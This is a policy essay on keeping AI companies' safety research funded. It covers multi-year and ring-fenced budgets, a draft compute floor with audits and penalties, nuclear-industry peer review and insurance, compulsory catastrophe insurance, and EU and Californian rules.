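A multi-year budget reduces how often safety work has to compete with products for money. If a team has a 95% chance of keeping its share at each budget decision, replacing quarterly reviews with yearly ones would raise its chance of keeping that share for four years from 44% to 81%. Two-year budgets would raise it to 90%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because managers look harder at larger commitments.

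Ring-fencing matters most where resources are easy to move. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that serves research, customers and internal use. Managers can move chips within such a pool from safety research to customers without buying or selling anything. Ideally, only the board could lift a ring-fence. A ring-fenced budget can still shrink in real terms, as the Dutch flood fund did when the government withheld its inflation adjustment.

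A fast-growing company also needs a minimum safety budget that grows with it. A fixed amount of compute soon becomes a tiny share of the total, as it would under the narrowest reading of OpenAI's pledge.

Gan models an AI company that gives 50% of its compute to making models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Over 18 months, its models advance from fully automating coding to outperforming the best human experts. Raising the safety share to 14.8% throughout, using compute that would have gone to customers, lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Starting with a safety share of more than a third and reducing it later takes the same total compute from customers but lowers the chance to 51%, because early discoveries reduce the danger for longer. The 75% is an assumption from a worked example, so the comparison between schedules is more informative than the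 probabilities.

Companies might object that nobody yet knows how well safety research works. Gan tested how much catastrophe risk a regulator would add by fixing a constant share before finding out. The increase was at most 0.15 percentage points when safety research did not also make models more capable. When it did, the increase reached 5.9 points, because the rule cost less than expected and the regulator could have required more safety research.

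### A compute floor that outsiders could check

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the U.S. government require AI companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research. The share would start at about 5% and rise to about 25% once the rule worked well. Companies would have to publish the resulting code and findings, with limited exceptions, so a company that used this compute to improve its products would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors.

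The draft below builds on that proposal and settles the points that OpenAI's 2023 pledge left open.

| Term | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Base | All AI compute the company uses, whether it owns or rents the chips, in hours of a standard chip |
| Period | Each quarter, with no averaging over several years |
| Level | 5% for two quarters, then 10%, rising towards 25% if audits find that the work mainly improves safety |
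| Work that counts | Safety research and tests for catastrophic risks, with published code and results unless an auditor approves an exception; compute donated to outside safety researchers |
| Work that does not count | Product monitoring, ordinary product training and idle chips |
| Reporting | An outside auditor with an employee's access checks the records; within 60 days the company publishes its total compute, the amount that counted and a list of projects |
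| Penalty | The company owes twice the shortfall in the next quarter and cannot start a larger training run until it has provided it |

Suppose the floor is 10% and a company uses an average of 1 million standard chips in a quarter. It must devote 100,000 of them to safety research. If the auditor accepts only 80,000, the company must provide twice the 20,000 shortfall in the next quarter, or 40,000 chips, on top of that quarter's 10%. Without the doubling, a company whose compute was growing quickly would gain by postponing the work until the shortfall was a smaller share of its total.

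A rule that sets a minimum share of compute for safety has to base that share on the compute a developer uses, not the chips it owns, because some developers mostly rent their chips, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains. Outsiders cannot measure that use accurately by themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that Google DeepMind had the equivalent of 1 million to 2.5 million H100s, which are standard AI processors, in late 2025. A 10% floor could therefore mean 100,000 to 250,000 chips, so the rule needs an auditor inside the company.

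The draft doesn't count product monitoring toward the 10% minimum for safety spending because, at a company like OpenAI, monitoring alone could nearly meet that minimum without any research on future models. Monitoring should have its own requirement.

Starting at 5% gives auditors time to learn to recognize safety research, but it conflicts with Gan's finding that early work is the most valuable. Limiting the trial to two quarters is a compromise.

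Gan also concludes that Anthropic should take the extra compute from capability research rather than from customers, because it spent at most 27% of its compute budget on paying customers in the first half of 2026. This conclusion is uncertain because the other 73% includes free users and some safety work.

### The proposal to spend a third on safety

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. They cited estimates that only 1% to 3% of AI publications were about safety. They argued that making models larger would not by itself solve the main safety problems, and that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early.

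The proposal covers more than catastrophic risk. It includes work on bias, reliability, understanding how models work, testing for dangerous abilities and defending society against misuse. This breadth makes the target easier to meet, even for a company that does little research on controlling future systems.

Giving safety a third of research compute would give it much less than a third of all compute. In Gan's starting allocation, safety and capabilities research together use 55% of compute, so a third of that would be about 18% of the total. AI Futures Project's much stricter eventual target would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Safety would receive five-sixths of research compute.

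Companies show little sign of having adopted the one-third target. OpenAI's 20% pledge came before the proposal and was a share of a different total. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, wrote that investment in safety jobs looked like "a rounding error" beside spending on more powerful systems. That comparison relies on a rough staffing estimate, which leaves out compute. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* instead uses an AI model to classify the titles of companies' publications, but companies may publish safety research more readily than commercially valuable discoveries. Neither method can establish whether a company spends a third of its research budget on safety.

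### How nuclear operators check and insure one another

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, they gave the institute authority to press individual members for changes because they recognized that one operator's failure affects all of them. AI companies have a similar reason to check one another if governments would shut down the whole industry after one company's catastrophe.

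INPO reviews plants before anything goes wrong. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), when reviewers find a serious enough weakness, they record it and its causes as an "area for improvement" and work with the plant to correct it. INPO also sends the whole industry reports on accidents and trends. A plant manager can therefore receive criticism from experienced peers even in a year without accidents.

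Insurance gives operators another financial reason to keep spending on safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes how American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases premiums partly on an engineering rating. An operator that neglects its plant can therefore pay a higher premium the following year, even without an accident.

Investors own American Nuclear Insurers, while nuclear plant operators own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers losses such as damage to their plants. According to AM Best, which rates insurers, the mutual's engineers work closely with members to prevent losses. The link between inspection results and premiums is better documented at American Nuclear Insurers than at the mutual.

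INPO membership is voluntary, but Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that a plant outside it would find it almost impossible to get insurance. Devanney adds that federal law had made operators, in effect, insure one another against a major accident. If this is right, an operator can't easily leave INPO to save money after a few calm years.

Hausman found that reactors became no less safe under profit-seeking owners, which is consistent with this system working. But federal inspectors also work at every plant, so the finding does not isolate the effect of peer review or insurance. The industry oversees INPO, so reviewers could become reluctant to criticize colleagues, which could weaken the system. If AI companies adopted peer review, reviewers from a competitor could learn valuable trade secrets, so independent experts or retired staff might be more acceptable.

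### Compulsory insurance for AI companies

Insurance can also make people less careful because someone else will pay for the loss, an effect called moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* asks when insurers do enough to outweigh this effect. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for an AI insurance company. Insurers can inspect customers, charge riskier ones more, fund safety research or refuse cover.

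Trout finds that insurance is most promising as a way to reduce harm from rare catastrophes, where customers and competitors give companies too little reason to be careful. Studies of pollution insurance support this. Insurance against severe accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm, while insurance against small, frequent releases sometimes led to more pollution.

Trout recommends requiring a few leading AI developers to carry insurance that covers only catastrophes, preferably from one specialized mutual insurer. With a single insurer, companies could not shop around for the least demanding inspector, and the insurer would keep the benefits of its own safety research. Trout would also ban pure captives, insurers that a company owns and uses to insure only itself, because they provide no independent check.

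A legal requirement to carry insurance would bar a company from dropping its policy after several quiet years. But it would need better enforcement than the American mortgage rules on flood insurance. An AI law could require the insurer to warn the regulator before any policy ended.

Insurance premiums would give a company little incentive to spend on safety unless the cover were enormous. Suppose the company with a 0.5% yearly chance of causing $5 trillion of harm had to carry $50 billion of insurance. A fair premium would be $250 million a year, and halving the risk with a $2 billion safety programme would save at most $125 million of that. The saving would match the programme's cost only if the cover were $800 billion, and Anthropic doubts in its prospectus that insurers could cover such a catastrophe.

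An insurer's power to refuse cover could matter more than its prices. A company that cannot legally operate without insurance has to meet the insurer's conditions, even if doing so costs more than the premium.

Insurers would also have to judge a risk with almost no history. Trout concludes that insurers price known dangers fairly well, even with scarce data, but that unforeseen kinds of disaster have caused ruinous losses. After the September 2001 attacks, affordable terrorism insurance disappeared until the government intervened.

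If courts hold companies liable only for falling below normal industry practice, an insurer can limit its losses by keeping that standard low. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was as careful as its competitors.

### What European and Californian rules require

The European Union's code and California's SB 53 both create duties that could protect safety work, but neither sets a level of spending.

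| Subject | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | One optional way to comply with the binding AI Act | Binding on large developers of advanced models |
| Safety resources | "Appropriate" staff, money, information and compute | No specific requirement |
| Time for evaluations | At least 20 business days suggested for most risks | No minimum |
| Outside evaluation | Required, with exceptions | Company must describe its approach |
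| Minimum spending | None | None |

The code's resource requirement is flexible because it defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for managing the risk. An evaluation team can still cite the code's 20-day example when executives want a faster release. The code also calls for adequate compute, including enough to repeat tests.

The code recommends that the executive who monitors risk management not also run research or product development. At OpenAI, Mia Glaese is responsible for both research and safety, so another executive would have to do this monitoring. The European Commission's power to enforce the underlying rules was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

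California's *SB 53* (2025) relies on companies' own promises. An AI developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. If it changes the plan significantly, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days.

The law could therefore make a voluntary compute floor enforceable, because a company that wrote the floor into its published plan and then missed it could face a penalty. But the company could also remove the floor if it explained why, and the threat of a penalty gives it a reason to keep its promises vague.

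The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Lawmakers reduced it from $10 million before passing the law, according to a California Legislature bill analysis. Anthropic earned $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity may deter a large company more than the fine.

OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* recommends SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as a starting point for federal legislation. A federal law closely modeled on SB 53 would make companies' plans more visible nationwide but would still let executives set safety budgets.

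### What floors get wrong

A spending floor can protect wasteful projects. If a company's compute doubles every six months, a safety team with a constant share has to find good uses for four times as much compute each year, and it may not have enough researchers or ideas. Letting companies donate compute to outside researchers reduces this problem. Competition between projects inside the protected budget would also help, since the board can protect the total without protecting every project.

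Spending floors also give companies a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety work. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions better can make it both safer and easier to sell. Publishing the research discourages this relabeling, but AI Futures Project acknowledges that researchers may avoid testing a company's newest methods if publishing the results would reveal them. As an alternative, it suggests that auditors could keep some work private and estimate how much that work would improve the company's products.

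A company could meet a 25% compute floor and still release a dangerous model, because the floor regulates spending rather than risk. AI Futures Project therefore prefers, in the long run, a legal limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. Independent assessors would estimate whether each company meets the limit. To stay below it, a company might choose a safer design or withdraw a model, and a compute floor rewards neither.

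But such estimates are subjective, and companies would press assessors to lower them. AI Futures Project also warns that a limit on near-term risk might do little for research that pays off years later. A floor is best at protecting that kind of research, while risk limits are better suited to decisions about releasing or using a model.

The Institute for Progress suggests giving companies incentives to move resources to safety or customer services once automated AI research crosses a danger threshold. This avoids paying for protection before there is evidence of danger. However, safety research takes time, and a company has the most to lose from moving its compute when its models are improving fastest.

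### When cutting a programme is right

A company should be free to end a programme for reasons that would be sound whatever happened next. It can drop an evaluation if a cheaper one finds the same dangers, or stop guarding a system it has shut down. It can also end protection that costs more than a careful estimate of its benefits, including those to people outside the company. Anthropic's interpretability researchers gave technical reasons for abandoning their most ambitious goal and named the work that would replace it, which is much better than citing a lack of accidents.

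If the evidence is unclear, a company can start with a small, reversible cut. It could switch off one monitor for a tenth of the activity it covers and keep planting faults there. If the remaining monitors find as many faults as before, the company can save the money. If they find fewer, the company has learned what the monitor was worth while keeping most of its protection.
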